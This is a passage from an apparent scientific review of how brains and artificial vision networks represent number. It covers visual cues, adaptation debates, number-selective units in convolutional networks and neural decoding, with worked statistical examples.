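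Estimates rose strongly with number, and no single cue could explain the rise. Gebuis and Reynvoet concluded that people combine cues and are unlikely to have a system that extracts number independently of them. But a biased estimate of number is still an estimate of number, as with the illusions described earlier. In this experiment, total area biased estimates by between 3% and 10% of the number shown, while the number itself varied almost fourfold. This comparison is rough because it ignores how much total area differed between the two groups of displays. The regression weights are a fairer measure, since each gives the effect of doubling one quantity.

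Gebuis and Reynvoet also argue that any judgement of number must depend on visual cues, because sets that differ in number always differ in some visible way. This is true, but a dedicated number system would also have to work from what the eye receives. And if sensory integration can mean any combination of cues, it includes total area divided by dot area, which equals the number of dots. The two theories then predict the same choices. Sensory integration is a distinct theory only if it specifies a combination that differs from number and predicts the resulting errors.

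The theory affects how researchers might design displays. Gebuis and Reynvoet suggest that controlling visual cues may only make the task harder, and that researchers might use natural displays instead. They note that adults can distinguish sets in a ratio of 7 to 8 without controls but only 6 to 7 with them. Natural displays would show how well people do in everyday life, but not whether they rely on number or on other cues, because these would change together. In *Visual stimulus parameters seriously compromise the measurement of approximate number system acuity*, Szűcs, Nobes and colleagues (2013) raise the related concern that the Weber fractions in earlier studies may reflect visual processing more than number.

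An odd-one-out task provides some evidence that people notice number without being told to judge it. *Is number a primary perceptual attribute?* (Burr, 2026) describes an experiment in which people saw three groups of dots and had to pick the one that differed, whether in number, density or area. They were best at noticing changes in which area and density combined to alter number, and worst when the two changed in opposite directions and left number constant. An observer who combined area and density equally would do the same, but that observer would still be tracking number, because number equals density times area.

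### People and artificial networks on the same displays

In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) used the number, size and spacing design to compare how 40 people and 144 artificial networks chose which of two images contained more dots. The researchers treated each set of three weights as a vector and measured its angle from the axis of each cue. A smaller angle means that choices followed that cue more closely. The total area axis is 45 degrees from the number axis, but the total circumference axis is only 18 degrees from it, so circumference is the hardest alternative to rule out as an explanation for the choices.

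People answered correctly on 83% of trials. On average, their arrow was 10.8 degrees from number and 18.4 degrees from total circumference, so number described their choices better. Yet 35 of the 40 people showed a significant bias from size, spacing or both. Of the two, only spacing had a reliable effect across the group.

Testolin and colleagues first trained the networks to reproduce images of dots, without any information about how many dots each image contained. They then trained a simple classifier, with feedback, to use a network's internal activity for two images to choose the one with more dots. They did this for networks trained on one pass through the images and for networks trained on 200 passes.

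| | Angle from number | Angle from total circumference |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10.8° | 18.4° |
| Networks after 1 pass | 15.6° | 11.7° |
| Networks after 200 passes | 4.5° | 16.0° |

After one pass, total circumference described the networks' choices better than number did, but after 200 passes number was clearly better. The classifier was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from changes in the networks' internal activity. Four-year-old children and adults differ in a similar way, in that adults give number much more weight and have somewhat smaller biases.

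The networks' choices followed number, as expected, since the classifier received feedback about number. The biases are more informative, because a system whose only task was to judge number still gave some weight to size and spacing. Similar biases in people therefore do not show that they are judging something other than number. The results after one pass also show that a network can receive feedback about number and learn the task reasonably well, yet still rely on something closer to circumference.

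### Number signals in early vision

Brain recordings show responses to number early in visual processing. Fornaciai and Park describe an experiment in which scalp electrodes recorded people's brain activity as they watched arrays of dots that varied in number, size and spacing. The viewers did not have to judge number. The signal at the back of the head followed number from about 75 milliseconds after the dots appeared, and a second response to number came at about 180 milliseconds. Size and spacing had much weaker effects.

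Fornaciai and Park then tested 33 people with very small sets (1 to 4 dots) and very large ones (100 to 400). The response at about 100 milliseconds differed between the two ranges, but from 160 to 180 milliseconds the signal varied with number in both. Different early processes may therefore feed a common later stage.

The early response is puzzling because cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process images, respond to edges and contrast in small patches of the scene, not to whole objects. Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022), in *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*, offer an explanation based on contrast energy. Any image can be broken into striped patterns of different widths and orientations. The Fourier power of each pattern measures how much contrast it contributes, and the sum of these powers is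 the image's contrast energy. Paul and colleagues found that, for displays with a fixed contrast, this total closely follows the number of dots and depends little on their size or spacing.

*Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* (Zhang, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2025) explains how contrast energy could produce the signal in early visual areas. A V1 cell responds to stripes of a particular width and orientation, so the combined activity of many such cells reflects contrast energy across the whole range of widths and orientations. Brain scans support this account, since responses in early visual areas follow the logarithm of contrast energy slightly more closely than the logarithm of number.

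Park and Huber (2022), in *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, object that Paul and colleagues added up the power only to a certain fineness of pattern, and that this cut-off depended on the size and grouping of the dots, so the visual system could not set it in advance. Parseval's theorem gives some support to this objection. It implies that the power of an image, summed over every pattern, depends only on how much the image's brightness varies overall. For small white dots on a black background, that variation grows with the dots' total area, whatever their number. The close match with number must therefore depend on how the sum is weighted or where it stops.

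Park and Huber proposed a different mechanism and tested it in a simulated network with one layer and no training. Each unit responds to a bright spot surrounded by darkness, and the units come in six sizes. The mix of sizes removes most of the effect of spacing. When dots move apart, small units respond more, because neighbouring dots no longer fall in their inhibitory surrounds. Large units respond less, because they no longer receive the dots as a single group. The two changes nearly cancel, and the total response follows the total area of the dots.

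The remaining effect of size largely disappears with divisive normalization, a process found throughout the brain in which cells inhibit their neighbours. The network divides each unit's response by the activity around it:

response = D / (c + activity of the unit and its neighbours)

D is the unit's input and c is a small constant. The full model also raises the inputs to a power and gives nearby units more influence. Suppose that c is 1 and that a dot produces an input of 10 in a single unit with no active neighbours. The response is 10/(10 + 1), or 0.91. If a larger dot doubles the input to 20, the response is 20/(20 + 1), or 0.95, a rise of only about 5%. But two separate dots with inputs of 10 each give a total response of 1.82, twice that of one dot. The total therefore rises much more when dots are added than when they are enlarged.

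In simulations with 5 to 20 dots, the regression weight for number was 13.7, compared with 1.5 for size and 0.8 for spacing. The network also reproduced several human illusions. Its response was 3% smaller for dots grouped in pairs than for scattered dots, and people also underestimate grouped dots. The response shrinks because nearby dots inhibit each other. If the two dots in the example are close enough to inhibit each other fully, each gives a response of 10/21 and the total falls to 0.95, barely more than for one dot. Mixing very different dot sizes reduced the response by 5.9%, and people underestimate mixed sets by about 5.5%.

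When thin lines join the dots in pairs, people underestimate the number by up to 20%, but the network's simulated response fell by only 6%. Park and Huber suggest that this illusion requires later cells that respond to more complex shapes. When they simulated very small, densely packed dots, the response became less sensitive to number and more sensitive to size and spacing.

### Rival explanation or mechanism

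Any system that estimates number from an image has to begin with quantities that are not number, such as local contrast. Finding that a simple computation tracks number, as contrast energy and divisive normalization do, therefore doesn't by itself show that the brain does not represent number. The computation could be an alternative to a number representation or an early step in producing one. Zhang and colleagues favour the second reading, and point out that number could easily be computed from contrast energy.

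Displays in which number and a simpler quantity, such as contrast energy, do not change together can help decide between these interpretations. For example, joining dots with lines adds contrast to the image, yet people see fewer items. Perceived number therefore cannot be a direct readout of contrast energy, and some later process must group the dots into objects. This result does not show that V1 represents number. Activity in V1 fits contrast energy slightly better than number, so contrast energy may be both a rival explanation for the V1 signal and part of the mechanism behind the number sense.

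The evidence for number is stronger further along the visual pathway. Harvey and Dumoulin scanned eight people and compared how well number and other visual features predicted responses in a parietal area. Total circumference was particularly hard to rule out, because its logarithm rose in step with the logarithm of number in four of the five types of display. In the fifth type, circumference was constant, but the parietal responses still varied with number much as they did in the other four, which circumference could not explain. Harvey and Dumoulin also required each model to use the same tuning curve for every type of display. This made the test harder to pass, since the model's preferred value could no longer vary to suit each type.

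### The dispute over adaptation

Adaptation is another way to find out what the visual system represents. After people look at something moving downwards for a while, a stationary object seems to drift upwards, which suggests that some cells specifically represent motion. In 2008, David Burr and John Ross reported a similar effect for number. After people looked at a dense field of dots, a moderate number of dots in the same place looked like far fewer. Burr and Ross concluded that people sense number directly, as they sense colour.

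A dense field differs from a sparse one in more than number, so the psychologist Frank Durgin objected that the visual system was adapting to texture density rather than number. He suggested that experiments across the senses could help settle the question, and Burr's review describes several. Rapid sequences of flashes, sounds or touches made later sets seem less numerous, and slow sequences had the opposite effect. Tapping with a hidden hand also changed how many dots people saw, although taps, like sounds, have no visual density.

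Adriano and Velde (2025), in *Numerosity adaptation resists filtering*, used illusory dots, which people see at gaps in a grid of lines. Displays with more illusory dots had lower texture density, so adaptation to density and adaptation to number should shift people's judgements in opposite directions. The judgements shifted in the direction expected from adaptation to number.

Yousif, Clarke and Brannon (2024) challenged the effect with a different explanation, which concerns individual dots and does not require adaptation to number. They proposed that the visual system filters out "old news", meaning items that have not changed. If a new dot appears where an old one has just been, people are less likely to notice it, so the whole set seems to contain fewer dots. Yousif and colleagues also could not reproduce an adaptation effect between sound and vision.

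Burr argues that several results contradict the filtering explanation. Filtering can only make a set seem smaller, yet people have reported that a moderate set looks larger after they adapt to a sparse one. Filtering should also matter most when old and new dots overlap, but Burr and colleagues found an effect of about two just-noticeable differences (the smallest change a person can reliably detect) whether or not the dots overlapped. Yousif and colleagues found that overlap made a difference, but it was about a fifth of a just-noticeable difference, which would leave 90% of the effect unexplained.

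Another possibility is that adaptation changes people's answers without changing what they see, for example if they say "fewer" whenever they are unsure. People should be least confident when two sets look equal, so researchers measured confidence as well as choices. After people tapped quickly or slowly, the point of lowest confidence shifted with the point at which the sets seemed equal. When the researchers instead paid double for one kind of correct answer, people's choices shifted but the point of lowest confidence did not. Benedetto, Anobile and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation acts directly on the sensory representation of numerosity*, found that confidence and response times also shifted with perceived number after adaptation to dots. These results are good evidence against a simple response bias, but they do not separate number from density, because adaptation to density would also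 change what people see.

Other recent work favours the critics. Zeljic, Morgan and Solomon (2026), in *No consistent bidirectional aftereffect from numerosity adaptation*, dispute a claim central to Burr's reply, that adaptation works in both directions. Durgin and Huk (2026), in *Density aftereffects depend on retinal (and not real world) adapter density*, separated the density of dots in the world from their density on the retina. The two differ when a surface moves nearer or farther away. The aftereffect depended on retinal density, as it would if it arose early in vision.

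Both sides may be partly right. Zhang and colleagues found that early visual responses rose less steeply with number when people had adapted to 20 dots than when they had adapted to one. The difference grew from V1 through later visual areas. But 20 dots also contain more contrast energy than one, so this does not show that the early areas adapt to number itself. Park and Huber's network, which has no separate number system, also showed adaptation when they normalized its responses over time. Its response to 10 dots fell by 29% after 20 dots and rose by 27% after 5. Even adaptation in both directions could therefore come from early vision, although this network could not explain an effect of sounds or taps. *Numerosity adaptation reflects multiple levels of sensory processing* (July 2026) examines whether adaptation to low-level visual features contributes to number adaptation.

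Adaptation to dense dots is weak evidence for a number representation, because adaptation to density or contrast could produce the same effect. Effects that would be stronger evidence, especially those across the senses, are harder to demonstrate. Burr acknowledges that the effects of tapping and of sparse displays are subtle and do not show up in a quick demonstration under uncontrolled conditions. Whether number adapts may matter less for the number sense. Burr says that Yousif and Clarke now agree that number is a primary perceptual attribute, partly because people perceive it so quickly, and dispute only whether it adapts.

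### What a bee can see

All these methods depend on measuring the cues correctly, and the correct measurement depends on the observer. Burr notes that people switch from judging separate items to judging texture at about 2.3 dots per square degree in the centre of vision, but at about 0.5 dots per square degree 15 degrees from the centre. People can therefore judge the same display as separate items in one part of the visual field and as texture in another.

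The problem is greater with animals whose eyes differ from ours. Honeybees can learn to choose between cards by the number of shapes on them. Critics argued that the bees could instead have used spatial frequency, the fineness of the pattern. More shapes usually mean more edges, and so more fine detail. But ScienceAlert's *Bees actually can count new study suggests* explains that bees see only fairly coarse patterns, and that the earlier analyses included detail that may be too fine for them.

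Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026), in *Stimuli that fit*, recalculated the cues for the spatial frequencies that bees can perceive. The earlier analyses had also left out the low frequencies, or coarse patterns, on which bees rely most. The researchers argue that this omission may have created false correlations between number and spatial frequency. With the corrected measurements, spatial frequency no longer explained the bees' choices, and they concluded that the bees were responding to number.

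The reanalysis removes one rival explanation but does not exclude every other cue, such as the total length of the visible edges. The correction could instead have supported that explanation, because blurring an image can strengthen a correlation as well as weaken it. In *Bees pass the maths test*, a statement from Monash University, the team argues that experiments should match the senses of the species under study. Tests of artificial networks need the same care, because an image network may receive a shrunken copy of the picture that the experimenter measured, and a language model receives text as tokens, which are often fragments of words. Two sets of sentences with the same average number of words can still differ in their number of tokens, which would give the model an uncontrolled cue.

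## Number-selective units in artificial networks

In 2019 Nieder's laboratory applied its test for number neurons to an artificial network. The result started a dispute about the test, because researchers can show a network, unlike a monkey, as many images as they like and check whether the same units still pass.

### Number detectors in an object classifier

In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) built a convolutional network, in which each layer applies small filters across the whole output of the layer before it. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs to name the main object in each one, out of 1,000 categories, a task that did not involve number. The network named 49.9% of new photographs correctly.

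They then removed the part of the network that names objects and showed 336 images of dots to the rest. The images covered 16 numbers (1 and the even numbers from 2 to 30) and three types of display, with seven images for each combination. In the standard displays, every dot had a radius of about 7 pixels. The second type kept the total area constant and the average distance between dots nearly constant. The third mixed different shapes and, for sets of more than four, kept the outline around the whole set the same.

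Nasr and colleagues called a unit number-selective if it passed the two-way test from the monkey experiments at a significance threshold of 0.01. Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) qualified, which is close to the 10% of cells that met the same standard in monkeys without number training.

The units also had peaked tuning curves, as neurons do. Bell curves fitted their average responses better on compressed scales than on a linear one, although the fits did not distinguish a logarithmic scale from two power scales. About 78% of the units preferred 1, 2, 4 or 6.

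To test whether the units' responses could be used to compare numbers, Nasr and colleagues trained a small second network to decide from them whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right on 81% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was wrong, the units' average response to their preferred number was 91% of its level on correct trials, and monkey neurons show a similar drop. Nasr and colleagues concluded that number sense can arise as a by-product of learning to see objects. However, the second network received responses only from the selected units, so its accuracy does not show that they carry more information about number than the other 34,031.

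### Why more images removed the units

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis with more images. When they used 20 images for each combination of number and display type instead of seven, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 images it fell to zero. They concluded that the original units had appeared number-selective only because the sample was too small, and that the network had no number sense.

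They were right that 9.6% is not a stable property of the network, but chance can account for only a small part of it. At a threshold of 0.01, about 1% of units that do not respond to number will pass the test, which is 376 of 37,632. Nasr and colleagues found almost ten times as many. Adding images does not change this 1%, so if most of the selected units had passed by chance, their share would have levelled off near 1% as images were added, instead of falling to zero.

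The fall must therefore come from the other half of the criterion, which requires no significant effect of display type and no interaction. More data makes both easier to detect. Suppose a unit responds strongly to number but also responds slightly more to one display type than to another. The average difference is 2, in arbitrary units, and responses to individual images have a standard deviation of 10. The table shows how often a simple comparison of the two averages would detect the difference at p < 0.01.

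| Images per combination | Images per display type | Difference detected | Unit still qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 112 | 14% of the time | 86% of the time |
| 20 | 320 | 48% | 52% |
| 80 | 1,280 | over 99% | under 1% |

The unit is the same in every row, and only the amount of data differs. Applying the criterion means treating a failure to find an effect of display type as evidence that there is none, and such failures are more common with less data. More units therefore meet the criterion in a weak experiment than in a strong one, provided that the weak experiment has enough data to detect the effect of number.

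Some of the units that qualify in this way may not respond to number at all. A unit might instead measure the total length of the dots' edges, which rises with number in both kinds of display. In the standard displays, it rises from about 176 pixels for 4 dots to 704 for 16. In the displays with constant total area, it rises more slowly, from about 246 to 491. If the unit's response also depends on the dots' positions, seven images per combination may be too few to reveal this difference in rates, and the unit will look like a number detector.

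Other units may respond mainly to number but have a small bias, as human observers do. With enough images, the criterion excludes these too. A better method is to decide in advance how large an effect of display type is acceptable, and then estimate the effect. Suppose the unit in the table has average responses 30 apart for its most and least preferred numbers, and researchers will accept a display effect of up to a tenth of that, or 3. If they measure a difference of 2 with seven images per combination, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 4.6, so they cannot yet accept the unit. If they measure the same difference with 80 images per combination, the interval runs from 1.2 to 2.8, and they can. The original criterion would usually accept the unit with seven images and reject it with 80.

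In NeurIPS's published reviews of *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), one reviewer pointed out that the paper reported no correction for its thousands of tests and no effect sizes, so readers could not tell how selective the units were. The reviewer also wondered how far the tuning curves of biological neurons can be trusted as signs of number. That concern is reasonable, since small effects of display type are easy to miss in animal recordings too.

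### Untrained networks

Zhang and Wu also gave the same 336 images to an untrained network, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) were random. In this network, 12.8% of the units were number-selective, more than in the trained one. The averaged tuning curves of these units looked much like those of monkey neurons. The share of number-selective units also fell rapidly as the number of images grew.

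This removes the evidence that learning to recognise objects produced the units. Zhang and Wu went further, treating the result as absurd and as a sign that the method would find number neurons anywhere. In 2021, Gwangsu Kim, Se-Bum Paik and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea argued instead that number tuning in untrained networks is real and may explain how newborn animals can judge number before they have seen much.

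*Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (KAIST Breakthroughs, 2021) reports that the responses of these units were enough to perform a number comparison task, even when total area or dot size pointed to the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues traced the peaked tuning to units in earlier layers whose responses rise or fall steadily with number. A random mixture of these responses will sometimes peak at an intermediate number, as can the difference between two rising responses. Nasr and colleagues had found that silencing steadily rising and falling units in their network's last three layers hardly changed the tuning, but such units in still earlier layers could have produced it.

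An untrained convolutional network also has built-in structure. Its filters respond to local contrast and repeat across the whole image, and later layers pool the results. Park and Huber's network had no training either, and its response followed number closely. Researchers also differ in what they call untrained. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network, AlexNet. This destroys the learned patterns but keeps the mix of large and small weights that training produced.

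Nieder's group accepted the finding. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* cites number-selective units in both trained and untrained networks as evidence that number sense arises from built-in mechanisms.

More realistic images give a different result. *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* (Chapalain, Thirion and Eger, 2024) used photorealistic scenes with varying objects and backgrounds. In networks trained on objects, information about number persisted across these changes. Untrained networks could not discriminate the numbers, and their activity seemed to follow simple statistics of the whole image. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* also reports a difference between a trained and an untrained AlexNet, and attributes it to experience with rich images.

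These results can be reconciled. For dots on a plain background, simple image statistics such as total contrast can correlate closely with number, so random filters may be enough to produce number-selective units. In a photograph, a single patterned object can contain more contrast than several plain ones, so a network needs a way to separate objects from their background. An untrained baseline measures how much of a result comes from the architecture and the images rather than learning. When it matches the trained network, learning is not needed to explain the result, but the units' activity could still reflect either number or a simpler quantity.

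### Number without number-selective units

Zhang and Wu's claim that the object-trained network had no number sense does not follow from the loss of its selective units. Suppose one unit's response equals number plus dot size, and another's equals number minus dot size. Both fail the criterion because they depend on size, but their average equals number. A layer can therefore contain complete information about number even if none of its units responds to number alone.

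A NeurIPS reviewer made this point before the paper appeared and suggested training a linear probe on the whole layer. Zhang and Wu's second experiment also supports it. They trained a network of the same design on 9,600 dot images to identify which of the 16 numbers each image showed. It correctly classified 95.6% of new images of the same kinds, and 68.4% of the units in its final layer were number-selective. About 60% still qualified with 100 images per combination. Units can therefore pass the criterion with plenty of data, at least when training has made them insensitive to the display types used in the test.

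Zhang and Wu then made object size 50% more variable than in training. Accuracy fell to 64.2%, and with 100 images per combination no unit in the layer met the criterion for number selectivity. The layer still supported accuracy about ten times that of guessing, which would be right about 6% of the time with 16 possible answers.

The fall in accuracy is good evidence that the network had partly tied number to familiar dot sizes, since size is irrelevant to the correct answer. It is weaker evidence that the network had no general sense of number. Naming the exact number is a hard test, and a person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would correctly pick the larger of 26 and 28 dots on only about 60% of trials. The network's answers for a given number also formed a single cluster instead of scattering across the range. Accuracy stayed high for 1, 2 and 4, which Zhang and Wu compared to subitizing.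 Another reviewer considered that claim premature because Zhang and Wu had changed only dot size and had not tried new shapes, densities or levels of noise.

In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) tested the possibility that a network trained on photographs represents number in ordinary scenes but fails on the abstract dot images used originally. They generated images of everyday items such as bottles and doughnuts, and trained networks to recognise the objects, to identify how many there were, or to do both. They then used 16,000 test images to look for number-selective units.

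| Training | Number-selective units, out of 37,632 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 147 | 0.39% |
| Number | 19 | 0.05% |
| Both | 71 | 0.19% |

All three counts are below the 376 expected by chance from units that respond to nothing in the images. They can be this low only because nearly every unit responds in some way to the type of image, and so fails the rest of the criterion. The network trained on number alone had the fewest selective units, yet it scored 0.64 at naming the number in new images with familiar objects, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.06. The network trained on both tasks scored 0.69.

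Brandes and colleagues kept the total area of the objects constant in the training images, so a network could have learned to judge object size instead of number. But performance fell only modestly on images in which object size did not depend on number, which counts against that explanation. It fell further with unfamiliar objects.

Brandes and colleagues found little decodable information about number in the network trained only on objects, which appears to conflict with the results of Chapalain and colleagues. They suggest that the results differ because their decoders had to separate 16 closely spaced numbers, while Chapalain and colleagues used six widely spaced ones. A network can therefore seem to have or lack number information depending on how finely the decoder must distinguish numbers.

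Other studies find that number information does not depend on selective units. Brandes and colleagues report that Chapalain and colleagues could read number better from an object-trained network after excluding the number-selective units. *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks* kept only the units most relevant to behaviour and found that number detectors were not critical to how the population as a whole represented number. Upadhyay and Varma (2023), in *CNN Models' Sensitivity to Numerosity Concepts*, found distance and size effects in the internal activity of a network trained only to classify images.

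### What happens when a network learns number

If number-selective units appear without number training, they might be a foundation for later learning. Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, tested this by following units through training. Their network had already learned to recognise objects, and its four layers were named after brain areas: V1, V2, V3 and the intraparietal sulcus (IPS). They trained it to label displays of one to nine dots with the correct number, balancing the displays so that no single cue, such as total area or density, consistently varied with number.

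Accuracy before this training was 13.1%, close to the chance level of 11%. It rose to 77.0% after one pass through the training images and to 99.6% after fifty.

Mistry and colleagues used two definitions of a number unit: a strict one that excluded units whose responses depended on display type, and a broad one that included them. The table shows what happened to the units in the top layer, IPS, that had qualified as number units before number training.

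| Definition | Share of the layer before training | Kept preferred number | Switched to another number | No longer qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6% | 2.9% | 17% | 80% |
| Broad | 97% | 13.6% | 86% | 0% |

Before training, the responses of almost every unit in the layer varied with number, but the strict definition excluded most of these units. Only 13.6% of units kept their preferred number after training. About 11% would have done so if training had reassigned every unit to one of the nine numbers at random, which suggests that most of the initial preferences had little influence on the final ones.

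The researchers then disconnected the IPS-layer units that had kept their preference from the network's output. Accuracy stayed at 99.7%. When they instead disconnected all the other units in the layer, accuracy fell to 25%. They concluded that the spontaneous number units are not an essential foundation for number skills.

The trained network did not need these units, but only about 50 of the layer's roughly 25,000 units (0.2%) met the strict definition. Removing so few would probably make little difference whatever they represented, and keeping only those 50 would harm performance even if they were unusually informative. The accuracy of 25% is more than twice the chance level. A fairer comparison would remove or keep the same number of units chosen at random. Cutting connections in a trained network also can't show whether the units helped it learn. To test that, researchers would have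 to remove them before training and see whether learning became slower or worse.

Other measurements better support the idea that training built a new representation. In the IPS layer, the average width of the strict units' tuning curves shrank from 9.1 to 2.47, which is similar to the width in monkey parietal cortex. A width of 9.1 is nearly flat when the numbers run only from 1 to 9, and Nasr and colleagues' rescaled averages could have hidden tuning this shallow. Mistry and colleagues also measured whether each unit ranked the nine numbers in the same order across eight display conditions. Agreement rose from 0.34 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. This directly measures how stable a unit's response is, so it does not depend on failing to detect an effect.

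Over the first ten passes of training, accuracy rose with the share of newly tuned units (r = 0.80) when the count included units that also responded to display type. The share without those units did not predict accuracy. The units that researchers usually exclude as impure therefore seem to contribute to the network's answers.

### Counting unfamiliar objects

Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, built a network to count one to five items of a kind it had never seen, as a child who can count is able to do. They trained it on images of the letters B, C, D and E, and tested it on F, G, H and J at new levels of brightness. In a harder version of the task, it also had to ignore up to two copies of the letter A.

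Like an eye, Thompson and colleagues' network takes a series of glimpses, each sharpest at its centre, whereas a standard convolutional network takes in the whole image at once. One stream processes the contents of each glimpse, and another supplies its position. A further module combines the two over successive glimpses into a map of where the items are, and the network reads the number from the map. The network does not need to recognise a letter to count it, because an unfamiliar letter can still occupy a place on the map.

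| Network | Familiar letters | New letters and brightness | New letters and brightness, with distracters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 63.0% | 25.5% |
| Dual-stream | 99.0% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Dual-stream without glimpse positions | – | 48.0% | 52.7% |
| Dual-stream without glimpse contents | – | 80.4% | 42.1% |

Guessing would give 20%. In the last two rows, the researchers removed one input during both training and testing, so these results show what the network needs in order to learn the task. Both position and content matter, because position alone can be ambiguous when a glimpse falls between two items, and the contents don't show whether the network has looked at the same item twice.

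The two streams account for only part of the improvement. Thompson and colleagues also trained the two-stream network to produce the correct map. When they gave the standard network the same extra training, its accuracy on new letters rose from 63.0% to 90.7%, but it reached only 33.6% with distracters. Learning where the items are seems to be enough to count them in a simple scene, but ignoring some of them also requires linking each item's identity to its location.

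Thompson and colleagues' network learned to name exact numbers up to five. They did not design it for sets of tens or hundreds, and it is not a model of approximate number judgements. Zhang and Wu's network also did well with very small numbers when dot size changed. But changing an object's shape is a different test, and the standard network failed it within this range.

The units that combine the glimpses also have peaked tuning curves that fit better on a logarithmic scale. Researchers have found peaked tuning in untrained networks, in networks trained on objects or number, and in a network that counts by moving its gaze. They therefore cannot infer from the same curves in a brain how the brain arrives at number.

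## Decoding number from neural activity

A decoder combines the activity of many cells into a single estimate of number. This lets it recover information about number that no single cell carries.

### Training and testing a decoder

A linear decoder multiplies the activity of each cell by a weight and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here x₁ to x_d are the activity levels of d cells, w₁ to w_d are the weights, and b is a constant. In the earlier example, one unit's response was number plus dot size and another's was number minus dot size. Weights of ½ and ½ recover number exactly, while weights of ½ and −½ recover dot size.

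To train the decoder, researchers record neural responses to known numbers, and an algorithm finds the weights that bring the decoder's estimates closest to those numbers. The researchers then fix the weights and test the decoder on new recordings. If the decoder must assign each response to one of a few categories, it uses weighted sums to draw boundaries between the categories.

In *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, Seidler, Westendorff and Nieder (2026) trained a decoder on the activity of cells in the parietal area VIP. Two monkeys saw a cue for a number from one to five, waited a second, and then released a handle that many times. From activity during the wait, the decoder identified the number on 66.5% of trials, compared with 20% for guessing. It was right 99.6% of the time for one, 86.3% for two, 55.9% for three, 41.3% for four and 49.3% for five.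 Like the monkeys, it mostly erred by choosing a neighbouring number. It probably did better on five than on four because five has only one neighbour in the tested range.

This result shows that someone who already knows the right answers can find a weighted sum of VIP activity that separates the numbers. The restriction to a weighted sum matters because a more powerful decoder can do much of the computation itself. It could learn to count the dots in an image from the raw pixels, which would not mean that the pixels represent number. A successful linear decoder shows that the information is in an accessible form, but not that any part of the brain computes the same sum.

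Seidler and colleagues also found that decoding was more accurate from number-selective cells than from the others, and concluded that the selective cells make a critical contribution. But they had selected those cells because their firing varied with number, so decoding from them was almost guaranteed to be more accurate.

### Training on one kind of display and testing on another

Most decoding studies in people use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains a great many neurons. If cells that prefer different numbers are unevenly spread, the pattern of activity across voxels will differ slightly between numbers. Evelyn Eger and colleagues showed in 2009 that a decoder could use such patterns in human parietal cortex to tell how many dots people had seen. The decoder still worked when low-level features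 of the displays changed between training and testing.

Successful decoding is much more informative when the test displays hold a different visual feature constant than the training displays did. Suppose the activity follows total dot area, not number. A decoder trained on displays with a constant dot size would learn to estimate number from area, because the two rise together. If it were then tested on displays with a constant total area, it would give the same estimate for every set.

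The test is less able to rule out total circumference, which rises with number in both kinds of display. It rises in proportion to number when dot size is constant, and with the square root of number when total area is constant. Suppose the two kinds of display match at 8 dots, and a decoder that relies on circumference is trained on constant dot size and tested on constant total area. It would estimate 4 dots as 5.7, 8 as 8 and 16 as 11.3. These estimates correlate with the true numbers at over 0.99, so a researcher who reported only the correlation, and not the estimates, would miss the error.

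In *Attentional amplification of neural codes for number independent of other quantities*, Castaldi, Piazza and colleagues (2019) used a high-resolution scanner to record brain activity while people attended either to the number of dots or to their average size. They found a number signal, independent of other quantities, along the dorsal visual stream, which runs from the back of the brain up to the parietal cortex. Attending to number strengthened this signal, a change that visual features alone could not easily explain.

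A change of format is a harder test, because a written numeral has no dot area or density at all. Seidler and colleagues cued their monkeys with either dots or numerals and compared decoding within and across the two formats:

| Trained on | Tested on dots | Tested on numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Dots | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| Numerals | 58.2% | 69.4% |

When tested on dots, the decoder did about equally well whether it was trained on dots or numerals. When tested on numerals, it was nine percentage points less accurate if trained on dots, but its accuracy was still three times chance. However, dots and numerals for the same number required the same movements, so the shared pattern could be a movement plan, such as releasing the handle three times. A decoder trained while the cue was visible scored 47% in that period and 32%, still above chance, during the wait, when the monkeys were preparing to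 move. Part of the code therefore carried over, but much of it changed as the movement approached.

Human results differ more between formats. Eger and colleagues could predict the number of dots with a decoder trained on numerals, but could not predict numerals with a decoder trained on dots. Noise could produce some of this asymmetry. Training averages over the noise in many trials, whereas each test pattern keeps its own noise, so it can be easier to train on a weak signal and test on a strong one than the reverse. Eger and colleagues did find that numerals were harder to decode than dots. In a doctoral thesis, Lin reports distinct representations for the two formats in recordings made during surgery from electrodes in the human parietal cortex.

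Failure to generalise can also be informative. In *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and numerical absence in the human brain*, Barnett and Fleming (2026) addressed the earlier question of whether responses to empty sets represent zero or mere absence. They used magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. The numeral zero and empty sets of dots shared a signal, but it did not extend to the absence of a stimulus in a task that did not involve number. A non-significant result alone would have been weak evidence, because a decoder can fail for many reasons, including differences between the tasks. Barnett and Fleming also used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses and so can support the conclusion that there is no shared signal.

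### Perfect fits without information

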